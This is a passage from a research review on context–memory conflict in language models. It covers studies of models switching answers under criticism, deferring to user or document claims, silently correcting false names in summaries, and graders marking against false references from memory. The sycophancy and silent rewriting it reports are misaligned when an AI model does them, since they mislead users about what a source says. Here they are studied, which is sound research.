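An earlier experiment isolates the effect of a model seeing its own previous answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave Gemma advice from a second, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and let Gemma change its answer. Some conversations showed Gemma's first answer, while others replaced it with "xx". When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched in 39.2% of cases if the answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden.

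Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer. In an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was displayed. On the latitude questions, the effect of showing the first answer disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that it came from a different model. Gemma changed that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

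Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model has confidence p in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right with probability a chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its first answer should become

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

This is below one half only when p is less than a, so the model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own first answer. With that answer hidden, Gemma behaved quite differently:

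| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Unless it was quite confident, Gemma usually took the advice of an adviser who was right only half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. So a model can be too ready to accept a contradiction and also too attached to an answer it has already given. Which tendency appears depends on whether the conversation contains the earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their questions were about obscure latitudes, so the results apply better to shaky knowledge than to firmly memorised facts.

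An earlier answer can even affect the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or "no" as the model's reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a related one, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In all 22 open models he tested, the inserted word shifted the probabilities of the next answer, although for some pairs of questions the shift was in the opposite direction. Nobody had contradicted the model or asked it to be consistent. A researcher who checks a model's closed-book knowledge and then presents the contradiction in the same conversation will therefore partly measure the effect of the check. Jeripity Venkata avoided this by starting a new session for each prompt, except where he wanted the earlier answer present.

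### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata tried. On 100 PopQA questions, he told the models to use only the false document, and all five gave its answer every time. He then told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 now gave the false answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. (These figures appear to exclude replies that matched neither answer. His breakdown by popularity implies about 5% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for DeepSeek over all 100 questions.)

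How often a model follows false information in its context depends on the procedure, so no single rate describes its behaviour. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 98% of cases when it saw only the false sentence, 84% when it had answered first, and 6% when it was instructed to use its own knowledge. Gemini's results also show that a model can have memorised an answer and not give it. Gemini accepted nearly every contradiction, even after answering first, but mostly stopped when the instructions changed.

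Sun, Bai and Dredze tested instructions more systematically in the final version of *Task Matters*, published in July 2026. They took questions from existing datasets that contain real passages supporting two different answers. To find out which answer a model treated as correct, they asked it about each one in several yes-or-no wordings. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so the two models were tested on very different sets of questions. Models also tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposes. Using several wordings reduces that problem, but the check still measures which answer a model accepts when shown it, not what it can recall unprompted.

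Each question came with passages at three levels of conflict. The first agreed with the model's belief. The second, also from the original datasets, made a plausible case for the other answer. For the third, GPT-4o rewrote the passage to make it implausible. For example, if a model believed that ejected boulders had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

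The researchers then set five tasks with the same material. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, including a version of the plausible passage with an added explanation:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
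| Answer from its own knowledge only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
| Combine the passage with its own knowledge | 89.9 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Answer from two passages | 87.9 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.0 |

The rows for a single permitted source show accuracy. The others show F1, which gives partial credit for incomplete answers.

Contradictions between the passage and the model's memorised facts did no harm when the model only had to copy a sentence, but a lot when it had to answer from the passage, even though the prompt told it not to use outside knowledge. On this second task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memorised facts. *Task Matters* describes this as the largest gap of any model, but its appendix shows gaps of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 36 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.2 is therefore not unusually bad at this, although its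 greater ability hasn't removed the problem.

The pattern isn't universal either. In tests of different instruction wordings, Mistral-7B scored higher on the passage-only task with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. Under neutral wording, it scored 57.5% with a plausible contradiction and 44.8% with an agreeing passage. Stronger wording didn't solve the problem. OLMo2-7B's average score over the tasks was 45.2 with the mildest wording, but 30.8 when it was told that it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use a source.

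When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.5, by contrast, gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction, but the two studies used different texts as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata gave GPT-5.5 one sentence with a randomly chosen false name and warned that it might be wrong. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave GPT-5.2 real passages for a competing answer that also has real support. Their prompt also allowed the model to list several correct options, and a reply that listed both answers would probably have counted as wrong. Some of GPT-5.2's errors may therefore be reasonable changes of mind about open questions.

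When a task called for both answers, models mostly gave only one. With a plausible contradiction, Qwen2.5-14B selected exactly the two expected options in 2.1% of cases when it had to combine the passage with its own knowledge, and in 10.2% when it had a passage supporting each answer. The F1 scores near 60 don't reveal this, because a reply that names one of the two correct options and nothing else scores 67.

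All six models scored higher on the two-passage task when the contradicting passage was implausible. An earlier version of *Task Matters* interpreted this as a preference for plausible text. The final version rightly drops that interpretation, because a model must report both sides to score high on this task.

### Explanations and repetition

Adding an explanation made most of the models follow a contradicting passage more, even when the task was to answer from their own knowledge. As the table above shows, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% when it had to answer from the passage, but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% when it had to use its own knowledge. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 42.2% on the first task and fell from 18.4% to 6.4% on the second. OLMo2-7B's accuracy did not improve on the first task and fell on the second.

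Explanations also make a passage longer, so the researchers compared them with the original passage repeated to about the same length. Repetition improved scores on the passage task about as much as explanations did, and hurt performance less when the models had to use their own knowledge. Repetition had a much stronger effect when the correct response included both answers. The figures below show the share of errors in which a model gave only the contradicting passage's answer, averaged over the models.

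| Contradicting passage | Combining passage and own knowledge | Two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| With an explanation | 35.5% | 23.2% |
| Repeated | 45.7% | 48.1% |

This fits the earlier GPT-4 results, in which restating a false answer reduced memorised answers more than adding invented detail did. Sun, Bai and Dredze suggest that models favour whichever answer appears most often in the prompt. If so, a search assistant that retrieves five copies of one press release may treat them somewhat like five separate sources.

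### Claims from users and documents

The experiments so far mostly do not specify who is making the false claim. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models the same answers, framed either as a user's opinion or as the content of documents. A typical pair was "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is bank, documents say". The claims could be right or wrong, and some prompts contained both a user's claim and a document's.

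From the results, they estimated how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. Dividing the user's figure by the document's gives a ratio below 1 if documents have more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, and averaged 0.90. Post-training increased the relative influence of documents, lowering the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3.

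On both datasets, documents were also better at misleading. The paper gives these average rates as examples:

| Source of the claim | Model kept its correct answer against a wrong claim | Model accepted a correct claim when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User | 41% | 87% |
| Document | 31% | 90% |

Depending on the dataset and source, between 67% and 96% of the models accepted most corrections but also gave up most of their correct answers when the claim was wrong. Li, Li and colleagues call such models "impressionable". Telling Qwen3-8B to rely on its own knowledge also helped a little, raising the share of correct answers it kept from 45% to 57% without making it less likely to accept corrections.

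The preference for documents may partly be a preference for confident wording. In these prompts, users "assume", "reckon" or "suppose", while documents "state" or "indicate". When the researchers put the claim in a full sentence about the question, the difference between sources nearly vanished, with ratios of 0.97 and 0.99 on the two datasets. Emphasising sources in the prompt also matters. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of source preferences in 13 models, found weaker preferences when the instructions no longer mentioned sources. The questions used by Li, Li and colleagues also covered common sense and school mathematics, and a model can work out an arithmetic answer without having memorised it.

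Sources influence newer models in a similar order. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim that a tempting wrong option was correct and varied the claim's source. Claims attributed to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool changed the models' answers far more often than claims from a user, which changed them more often than claims from a neutral third party. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the credible source's option. The order of influence also held when the model answered before seeing the claim.

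When a model defers to a user's false belief, researchers usually call it sycophancy and often explain it as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim affected the answers about as much as before. Seeking approval therefore seems to explain little of this behaviour, and a general tendency to use whatever is in the prompt seems to explain more.

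They also compared the models on a mixture of misleading claims and corrections:

| Model | Adopted a user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would score much better on a sycophancy test, but it also rejected most claims from credible sources, including corrections. Each figure averages over true and false claims, so the comparison doesn't show how well either model distinguishes between them.

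### Whether the contradictions disappear

Jeripity Venkata claims that his three regimes resolve four contradictions in earlier research. The claim is strongest for instructions and weaker elsewhere. His own results leave little doubt that the same model, given the same kind of false sentence, can behave in opposite ways depending on its instructions.

He attributes the gap between the results of Longpre and colleagues and those of Xie and colleagues to the coherence of their passages, but he didn't vary coherence in any of his own prompts. He also sees a contradiction between models that accept a single opposing passage and models that keep their answer when the prompt also contains support for it. Xie and colleagues had already found both patterns in the same models, so there was no disagreement between studies to resolve. He credits one of the two findings to a paper by Augenstein, but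 the identifier in his reference belongs to the paper by Xie and colleagues.

The evidence is against his central prediction that how well a model knows a fact matters mainly once its own answer is involved. When the prompt included only a false sentence, Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer to 94.7% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 72.0% of those about the most-viewed. The earlier experiments on memory strength and on countries' frequency, which used similar prompts, mostly had similar results. Most of the recent models in his own study followed the false sentence so consistently that an effect of knowledge would have been hard to detect.

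The boundaries between the regimes can also shift to fit the results. Commercial models showed almost no resistance when told what they had said, and he concluded that such prompts may not engage the model's own answer at all. He may be right, but if a lack of resistance is enough to put an experiment in a different regime, that result can't count against the theory.

He is also wrong that the regime matters more than the model. In his two-turn test, Gemini gave the false answer 96.0% of the time and DeepSeek 53.4%, a larger difference than answering first made for Claude or GPT-5.5. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differed by 57 points when given the same user claims. Within a regime, the wording of the question can matter just as much, as it did in the tests with false capitals. The three regimes are a useful list of conditions to match before comparing two studies, but they don't predict the rate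 either study will find.

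## Summaries and rewrites of texts the model disbelieves

In the experiments described so far, models answered questions, and it was often unclear whether they should give the true answer or the document's. A request for a summary is less ambiguous because the reader wants to know what the text says. A summary that corrects the text without saying so misreports it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, give the example of a student's work that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. Asked to summarise it, a model writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is correct, but it misreports what the student wrote, so a teacher who reads only the summary will conclude that the student got it right. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this error harmful factuality hallucination. It does most damage when the reader needs to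 find the mistake in the source, such as a wrong date in a contract. The model could avoid the error and still be truthful by reporting the claim and noting separately that it is wrong.

### How often models restore the true name

Li, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names in them with false ones, using two methods. The first converts a name into a list of numbers with BERT, an older Google language model, adds random noise, and picks the word in BERT's vocabulary whose numbers are closest to the result. The second asks a model such as GPT-4o for a different name of the same type and similar length, for instance Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They then told eight models to summarise the altered texts and sorted each altered name into one of four categories:

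- **Harmful factuality:** the summary contains the true name but not the false one.
- **Faithfulness adherence:** it contains the false name but not the true one.
- **Dual presence:** it contains both.
- **Entity omission:** it contains neither.

The table shows some of the results as percentages of all altered names. The last column is calculated from the others and covers only names that appear in the summary in either form.

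| Model | How the false name was chosen | True name restored | False name kept | Both | Neither | Restored, as share of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Noise | 5.35 | 10.66 | 0.65 | 83.34 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Noise | 2.81 | 11.42 | 0.52 | 85.25 | 19 |
| o4-mini | Noise | 7.65 | 10.01 | 0.93 | 81.41 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Noise | 4.78 | 17.95 | 1.10 | 76.17 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Noise | 1.88 | 29.70 | 0.91 | 67.51 | 6 |
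| GPT-4o | By a model | 2.11 | 18.71 | 0.86 | 78.32 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | By a model | 1.51 | 17.06 | 0.67 | 80.77 | 8 |

GPT-4o's rate of just over 5% looks low mainly because its summaries left out 83% of the altered names. When it mentioned a name altered by noise, it restored the true name about a third of the time.

Models restored names altered by noise about three times as often as names replaced by a model. The noise method always produces a single word, even if the original name had several, so some of its replacements probably looked like typing errors. This would fit the earlier finding that models reject implausible values more often. However, tripling the amount of noise barely changed GPT-4o's restoration rate.

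Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to this error. Within a family, the larger model usually restored more names, but o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, had the highest rate. The researchers also did not check which of the true names each model had memorised, so the larger models may have restored more names only because they knew more of them.

The rate also depended on where a name first appeared. GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the names altered by noise in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Most of this difference arises because summaries mention early names more often. Among the names mentioned, the rates are 41%, 31% and 21%, a twofold difference rather than a twelvefold one. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, found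 a similar bias toward early material when they gave models up to 50 short factual sentences and asked for an account of the topic. With 25 or more sentences, the models drew mostly on the first quarter.

Repeated names may explain the rest of the difference. In a check on names that a model had replaced, Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped every name that occurred more than once in its text. Among the names GPT-4o mentioned, the share restored fell from 11% to 7% for the first quarter and from 9% to 8% for the middle, and stayed at 7% for the end. One description in the paper suggests that the false name replaced only the first occurrence. If so, the true name still appeared later in the text, and GPT-4o copied some of the apparent corrections from there rather than recalling them from memory.

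The models also rephrased the texts. GPT-4o restored 10.47% of the names altered by noise. A rephrasing should keep every name, but 46% still counted as omitted. Some of these may have been paraphrased, since a program that looks for "US" will not find it in "American".

Adding a short prompt instruction to use only the given text, and not the model's "interior knowledge", roughly halved the rate of restored names in GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's summaries. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 5.88% to below 2.5%. All of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

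### A weak effect with obscure facts

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) expected disbelief to have a strong effect on mistakes but found only a weak one. They turned questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into short records of a subject, a relation and an object. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, dates or places, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open models then expressed the records as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored how faithful each sentence was to its record from 1 to 5.

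True records scored 4.49 on average and counterfactual ones 4.44. Language mattered far more. The smallest models scored 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, often because they failed to write in Upper Sorbian at all.

An average on a five-point scale can make occasional corrections look negligible. Under the scoring rules, a sentence with one wrong name or date loses one point, and a largely unfaithful sentence loses four. If silent corrections caused the whole difference of 0.049, they would have affected about 1% to 5% of the sentences. When a model had chosen the replacement names, GPT-4o restored 10% of the names it mentioned. These percentages measure different things, but they are closer than "over 5%" and "0.05 points" suggest.

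Several differences between the studies could explain the weaker effect. One is that the models often had no memorised fact for the record to contradict. When asked whether a record was factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the small ones did little better than chance. This lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest models reported claims almost perfectly even when they disbelieved them. They averaged 4.94 on records they judged factual and 4.92 on those they judged counterfactual.

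Kochelka and colleagues also gave much stricter instructions. They told the models to express every fact, add nothing and preserve all numbers and dates, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues' basic prompt only asked for a summary. In effect, the Czech study had a defence prompt from the start. Adding a warning that some records contradicted common knowledge, and an instruction to treat them as authoritative, changed the average score by only 0.012. The records also contained little besides the claims, while a Wikipedia article with one false name contains many clues to the true one.

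Some models still overrode the record. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain, a famous event in Czech history, to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected a record that dated an album by the singer Karel Kryl to 1848, because that was before he was born.

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 false premises. The models reliably corrected these claims when they stood alone, but often left them uncorrected when they were part of a request for a routine task. A person who wants a summary needs the model to leave the claim unchanged, but doing so would be harmful if the person wanted advice based on it.

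### Dangerous and offensive claims

Models report a claim much less faithfully when it is dangerous or offensive as well as false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents, each presenting its main claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair shared a template, but one made a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. Each model summarised both in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 99% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those it disbelieved, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. In the Llama 3.1 models, the gap grew with size, from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion.

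When they asked a question about each document instead, the average gap over 19 versions of open models was 30.6 points for safety-related claims, such as health misinformation and social prejudice. It was 9.5 points for ordinary facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for subjective matters such as political opinions, on which the models presumably had no firm belief. A memorised fact therefore seems enough to produce a modest effect, and training to avoid harmful content probably accounts for much of the rest. The records in the Czech and Slovak study were mostly harmless, which may be another reason for its weak result.

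Many of the overrides were not silent, although Zahraei and colleagues describe them that way. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reported the opposite of the source without comment for 46.9% of the safety-related documents. Claude did so for only 1.3% and openly refused to summarise 46.6%. A refusal is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone about the source. The scoring also counts a summary as unfaithful if it replaces "confirmed" with "claims" when describing a study's findings, although a careful human might do the same. The gaps therefore overstate how often a reader would be misled about the document.

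The same caution applies to their test on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Under the plain prompt, the seven models summarised between 37% and 46% of the posts unfaithfully. But most of these unfaithful summaries only softened the post's claim. Of all 4,592 responses, including some written after step-by-step reasoning, 2 reversed the claim.

Instructing models to report only what the document states worked less reliably here than the defence prompt had for names. The instruction raised overall faithfulness to the disbelieved claims by a median of 8.8 points, but faithfulness fell in 5 of 15 models, including a drop of 6.6 points in Gemma 3 12B. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a claim correctly and then added a separate note of disagreement. Zahraei and colleagues count such responses as faithful, but the instruction ruled out these notes by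 also forbidding the model from adding its own opinion.

### Graders that remember the true answer

Kochelka and colleagues had 102,492 sentences to score, too many to read, so they used a model as the grader. This is common practice, but the source can contradict the grader's memory too. In the Confucius example, a grader that checks the summary against its memory instead of the source gets both marks wrong:

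| Summary of the student's work | Correct mark | Mark based on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period. | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Suppose a model summarises 90 of 100 false texts faithfully and silently corrects the other 10. If the grader wrongly rejects 9 of the faithful summaries but catches all the corrections, it will report that 81% were faithful, and the model will seem more resistant to the texts than it is. If the grader also wrongly accepts 9 of the corrections, it will report the correct figure of 90% despite misjudging 18 of the 100 summaries.

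Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately produced this error in 13 graders. They had each grader mark responses against reference answers, some of which were false. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference answer was Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. The response also named Bing Russell, so it should have passed, but GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and failed the response.

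When GPT-4o graded answers to Natural Questions, it accepted 94.5% of the responses that matched a true reference, but only 26.8% of those that matched a false reference drawn at random from answers of the same type. With more plausible false references, it accepted 71.2%. When the replacement reference agreed with the grader's own belief, the graders were almost as accurate as with the original references. This suggests that memory caused the errors, not a general failure to follow the grading instructions.

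Accuracy in the newer GPT-5 fell by less than 3 points when the reference was false, compared with 37.3 points for GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason before marking increased the drop to 40.3.

These tests used question answering, and a summary gives a grader more to check. *Task Matters* includes a small test with longer answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze had GPT-4o and human annotators mark 50 responses, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, and 0.90 among the humans. In one disputed case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home. The reference answer was yes, and the passage agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The response repeated the passage faithfully, and GPT-4o marked it wrong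 because the advice was incorrect and could be harmful. An aversion to dangerous advice, as well as memory, may therefore have contributed to this mark. Sun, Bai and Dredze used multiple-choice questions for most of their main experiments to avoid such errors.

Grading of this kind is usually more reliable when the references are true. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a hand check of 30 marks given by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error, where the grader used its own knowledge instead of the reference. But studies of context–memory conflict use false sources on purpose, which makes them especially prone to this bias. Zahraei and colleagues used Qwen-2.5 32B as their grader, and Lee and colleagues found that this model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 66.4% when the references were random false names. However, its decisions about which summaries were faithful agreed almost perfectly with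 human ones (kappa 0.952). Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid this bias by searching for names with a program that has no memorised facts.

Kochelka and colleagues show how much the choice of grader can matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores for true and counterfactual records differed by 0.177 points, three to four times the difference in Kimi K3's scores for the same sentences. DeepSeek was less reliable. On 108 sentences set aside for a final check, its agreement with human scores was 0.35, compared with 0.71 for Kimi, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have reported a much clearer conflict between the records and the models' memory.

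It is less clear that DeepSeek's memory caused the difference. Kochelka and colleagues asked both graders which sentences were counterfactual. DeepSeek scored the sentences it labelled counterfactual 0.10 points lower than those it labelled factual, but human annotators also scored them 0.05 lower, and DeepSeek's gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Kimi's scores differed less between the two groups than the humans' scores did. Neither grader scored the sentences it labelled counterfactual lower than humans did.

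Kimi was biased too. It was more generous than the human annotators by 0.35 points for true records and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference between those figures is about four times the 0.049-point effect that Kimi measured. The human sample contained an unusually large share of difficult cases, so the difference may be smaller over all the sentences, but even about a quarter of it would account for the entire effect.

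## Facts that changed after training

In most of the experiments so far, the supplied text was false. Fewer researchers have tested true updates, partly because this requires facts that changed after every model in the test had been trained.

### A test with real updates

In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) built such a test, WikiRecentChanges, from Wikidata. They searched a December 2025 copy of the database for facts that began that year, such as a player's new team or a politician's new office. This gave them 2,380 changed facts (their breakdown by type totals 2,350). They added about as many facts of kinds that rarely or never change, such as people's birthplaces and mothers.

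Another model, Qwen-3-14B, then generated a plausible false answer for each fact and a short paragraph supporting it. It also paraphrased Wikipedia into a true paragraph of similar length. In one pair, the baseball player Juan Soto joins the New York Mets in the true paragraph and the San Diego Padres in the false one. The prompt instructed the models to judge whether the paragraph was trustworthy and not to use it just because it was provided.

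The table shows the results in percentages. The last column covers only stable facts that the model had answered correctly with no text.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy on stable facts | Gave a true update | Gave a false update | Gave a false answer on a stable fact it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.0 | 83.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.9 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
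| OLMo-3-7B | 38.2 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 42.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.9 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 68.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 35.0 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.0 | 63.7 | 60.6 | 43.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 51.5 | 44.7 | 38.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, recalled more stable facts than any other model tested but gave the true update only 63.7% of the time, against 80.5% for the much smaller Qwen-3-8B. Among changed facts whose new value the model could not state unaided, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its closed-book answer in 14.1% of cases and Qwen-3-8B in 6.1%. This 8-point difference accounts for less than half of the 19-point gap between the two models in giving the update for those facts. The rest comes from answers that matched neither the update nor the closed-book answer, and Wallat and colleagues do not break these down.

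Some of the missed updates probably weren't caused by resistance to new information. Six of the eight models gave false updates more often than true ones, and there is no obvious reason for resistance to be stronger against true updates. The difference more likely arose because Qwen-3-14B wrote each false paragraph around a single answer, while the true paragraphs had to follow Wikipedia. Nearly a fifth of the questions also ask which award somebody received, and the expected answer is the 2025 award, even though an older one is still correct.

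The researchers also did not check whether the models had memorised the old values. The closed-book test compared the models' answers only with the new values. Many of the changes concern little-known athletes and officials, so the models may never have learned the old values. In the written reasoning for 1,000 true updates, GPT-OSS-120B identified a conflict with its own knowledge in only 19.6% of cases and Qwen-3-8B in 10.2%.

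GPT-OSS-120B looks better in the last column of the table. It gave the false answer for 43.0% of the stable facts it knew and 77.4% of those it didn't. Wallat and colleagues write that knowing the answer had little to no effect on acceptance, which fairly describes Gemma but not either GPT-OSS model. Qwen-3-8B accepted true updates and falsehoods about facts it knew at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS-120B missed more updates but was much more selective about what it accepted.

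### Asking whether a fact can change

A model that takes into account that Soto can change teams but not birthplaces should be open to a text that gives him a new team and reject one that gives him a new birthplace. Wallat and colleagues examined whether models reason this way and whether it helps.

A little probability shows how much it could help. Suppose the model is sure what was true at its cutoff, the fact has changed since then with probability q, and texts like the one in the prompt are right with probability r. If false texts pick among the other possible answers at random, the odds in favour of the text over the stored answer are

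q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r).

If a source is right 95% of the time and there is a one-in-three chance that the player has moved, the odds are 9.5 to 1 in favour of the text. A birthplace doesn't change, so the text can be right only if the model's memory is wrong. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the odds are more than 50 to 1 against the same source. But the chance that a player has moved is the same whether the text names the Mets or the Padres. How changeable a fact is therefore indicates how far to distrust memory, but it can't distinguish a true update from an equally plausible false one.

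To see whether models reasoned about change, the researchers had Qwen-3-14B read the written reasoning of six models. Without any prompting, the models used changeability to settle the matter in 3–36% of cases for changed facts and at most 1.3% for stable ones. The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. One gave today's date and the model's cutoff, and the other also told the model to put special emphasis on whether the answer would change over time. GPT-OSS-120B responded as follows:

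| | Standard prompt | With dates | With dates and emphasis on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about change (true updates) | 20.0% | 24.6% | 60.6% |
| Gave a true update | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Gave a false update | 60.6% | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| Gave the right answer on a stable fact despite a false text | 33.6% | 34.4% | 33.9% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that the extra reasoning did not improve factual accuracy. This is true for stable facts, where the results did not change. On changed facts, the model accepted more true updates, but its acceptance of false ones rose by more. If a search tool returned true and false paragraphs equally often, correct answers about changed facts would rise from 35% to 40%, and invented ones from 34% to 40%. The formula predicts this result when a prompt raises the model's estimate of q without giving it better information about r. The shift was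 larger in GPT-OSS-20B, while some of the smaller models barely changed or became slightly less likely to accept updates.

The researchers argue that where models fail on stable facts depends on their size. When given a false text about a stable fact, Qwen-3-8B detected a conflict in only 16.8% of cases, even though they had chosen the sample so that it could answer half of the questions correctly. GPT-OSS-120B detected a conflict in 42.3% of cases and mentioned how changeable the fact was in 79.0%, but used that assessment to accept or reject the text in just 3.5%. They interpret this as a failure to act on a sound judgement.

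On a more charitable reading, a model that remembers where Soto was born can reject a false birthplace directly, without first noting that birthplaces don't change. Noting this wouldn't help a model that didn't know the birthplace. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer for 56.6% of the stable facts it knew, so it must usually have done so on other grounds. The real failure is that it gave the false answer for 43.0% of these known facts. Written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge.

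GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about change least often when the prompt said the paragraph came from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, even though that date most clearly explains why the paragraph might disagree with what the model had memorised. It reasoned about change in 20.2% of true updates with the 2025 date, 28.1% with no date and 35.6% with a 2023 date. The researchers did not report how the dates affected the model's answers.

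### When the text mentions the old answer

An earlier study used real documents and found very little resistance to new information. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, asked models questions from six reading-comprehension datasets without the accompanying documents. They kept the questions on which a model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document, and asked again with the document in the prompt. For example, when asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the model first answered malaria, but the document said cholera.

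The three main models, all from 2023, kept their wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. They gave a different wrong answer far more often. Llama 2-7B, for example, kept its old answer 1.6% of the time on average but gave a different wrong one 21.3% of the time. Most errors therefore came from poor reading or strict scoring, as in part of the later GPT-OSS results.

In the few cases where a model kept its old answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, a model had answered Beyoncé when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its answer. On Natural Questions, Llama 2-7B's original wrong answer appeared in 8.9% of all the documents it was given, but in 59.8% of the documents after which it kept that answer. The model therefore kept its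 answer about 9% of the time when the document mentioned it and about 0.6% of the time when it didn't.

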